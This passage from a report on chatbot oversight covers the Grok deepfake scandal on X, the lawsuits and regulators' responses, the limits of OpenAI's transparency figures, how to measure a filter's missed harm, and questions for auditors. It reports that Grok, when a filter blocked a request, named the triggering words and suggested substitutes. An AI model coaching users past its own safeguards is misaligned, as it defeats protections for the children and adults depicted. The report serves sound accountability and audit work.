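Outsiders therefore recognised the problem nearly a week before X said anything, and X took another 11 days to announce a block for everyone. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children. At that rate, each day of delay meant about 270,000 more images, some 2,100 of which appeared to show children. Other counts are lower. The New Republic's *Two States Sue Elon Musk’s AI Company Over Deepfake Porn* gives 1.8 million in just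 over a week. The methods differ, but on any of these figures the failure was easy to find. Measuring a rare harm may take 300,000 readings, but if half of Grok's pictures were like those in the AI Forensics sample, someone who looked at ten random ones would almost certainly have seen several.

Whether X contained the failure on 14 January is still disputed. Virginia and Oregon sued X, xAI and their parent company SpaceX on 23 November 2026. According to Fox 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026), the Virginia complaint alleges that Grok's separate app and website kept making such images free of charge after X restricted its own tool in early January. Shortly before the suit, state investigators found that Grok still sexualised ordinary photographs and, when a filter blocked a request, explained which words had triggered it and suggested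 others. The complaint also alleges that nearly 30% of the flagged images of children were still public at least a week later. Stopping a chatbot doesn't remove what it has already published, so an operator also has to measure how long removal takes.

To explain the weak safeguards, Virginia alleges that Musk pressed staff to loosen the restrictions as xAI fell behind its rivals, and that xAI's safety team had two or three people before the image tool launched. The company says it does not accept sexual content involving minors or explicit pictures of real people without consent, and that it has strengthened its protections, according to the Russian report *Два штата США подали в суд на SpaceX из-за сексуализированных дипфейков* (2026). Musk wrote in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images. The US Justice Department sided with the company in August, arguing that only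 the users are to blame.

Regulators have moved slowly. In October 2026 Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content and said it was still gathering evidence, according to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It has also warned that current law limits what it can do about chatbots that are not part of a social network, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry in February.

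Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that X and xAI had broken the law by launching the tool without proper safeguards. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* includes the remark that "These measures should've been put in place at the outset". He recommended that X suspend Grok until it had such safeguards. JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026) reports that the companies rejected the findings and that he has no power to compel them.

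The European Commission opened a case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to examine whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions before adding them to the network (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The Commission had not yet decided the case when she wrote on 3 December. The €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X in 2025 concerned the network's blue checkmarks, according to Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

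### What operators publish

X's reports show that an operator can publish every year and leave out the service that causes the harm. Even when reports cover that service, outsiders may still learn very little from them.

For January to June 2026, OpenAI lists 620 government requests for non-content user data and 146 for content. Those figures measure government activity, while the 126,597 child-safety reports OpenAI made over the same six months measure its own work. The number of reports could rise, however, because abuse increased, detection improved or more people joined.

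A company can send many reports and still fail to give police the information they need. Virginia's complaint says that xAI sent more than 135,000 such reports between September and December 2025, about 34,000 a month compared with OpenAI's 21,000. But the complaint alleges that police could not at first use more than 90% of xAI's reports because the company had withheld basic data about users and their locations.

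OpenAI publishes more detail in Europe because the Digital Services Act requires it to. Its spreadsheets break down the company's actions in the EU by type of violation, how it detected the violation and what restriction it applied. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read them. OpenAI counts two actions on one piece of content separately, records warnings under the heading for suspensions, and classifies users' complaints by what the user alleged, even if reviewers found something else.

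The figures for speed need careful reading because OpenAI calculates the median time for a broad category as the median of its subcategories' medians, ignoring how many reports each received. Suppose one subcategory has 10,000 reports with a median of 48 hours, and two others have five reports each with a median of one hour. The published figure for the category would be one hour, although about half of the users who complained waited two days or more.

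Operators also report their successes. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of malicious users since February 2024, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. These reports describe methods that other companies can look for, but an outsider can't tell what share of the malicious networks was disrupted.

Four numbers would let an outsider calculate how well a filter works:

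1. how many conversations took place;
2. how many the filter flagged;
3. what share of the flagged ones reviewers confirmed as harmful;
4. what share of a random sample of unflagged ones was harmful.

In the worked example, 50,895 of 10 million conversations are flagged, and 1.8% of the flagged conversations and one in 100,000 of the rest are harmful. This implies that about 900 harmful conversations are caught and 100 missed, a recall of 90%. OpenAI's figures for the first half of 2026 include none of these four quantities.

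Companies have some reason to withhold figures on the harm their filters miss. A table of the categories and languages in which a filter performs worst would help attackers choose where to attack, although yearly totals for broad categories would help them little. The more serious problem is that an operator that looks harder for missed harm will find more of it and publish a worse figure than a careless competitor. Regulators could reduce this problem by prescribing the sample size and method, so that an operator that had read only 3,000 conversations could not claim a rate of missed harm below one in 1,000.

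### The questions an auditor should ask

An auditor should draw the samples and choose the dates and the night of the drill, because an operator that knows them in advance can prepare. The work is manageable for a small service. One person can read 3,000 of the city's unflagged conversations in about eight days, and if none is harmful, the city is probably missing fewer than ten harmful conversations a day.

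| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which services and features does the oversight cover? | A list of every place where the public can reach the chatbot, with a risk assessment dated before each launch |
| How much harm do the filters miss? | The auditor's own random sample of unflagged conversations, with its size and the upper bound it supports |
| Whom do they block by mistake? | A random sample of blocked replies, broken down by language and subject |
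| Do reviewers recognise harm when they see it? | Their results on hidden test cases, by category and by hour of the shift |
| What happened in the most serious recent cases? | Logs from the first flag to the last action, including recommendations that a manager overruled and the reasons |
| Who can stop the system, and how quickly? | An unannounced drill at night that covers every app and website |
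| How long did recent failures last? | Times from the logs for the start of the harm, the first warning from anyone, the stop and the removal of published material |
| Who approved the latest change? | The signed decision, the comparison with the old version, and a record of the data or instructions that changed |
| How much effort does it take to break the safeguards? | Red-team reports with the number of tries and hours, and retests of each repaired weakness |
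| What has the operator changed because of its reviewers? | Their findings set beside the changes that followed, with the age of each finding still open |
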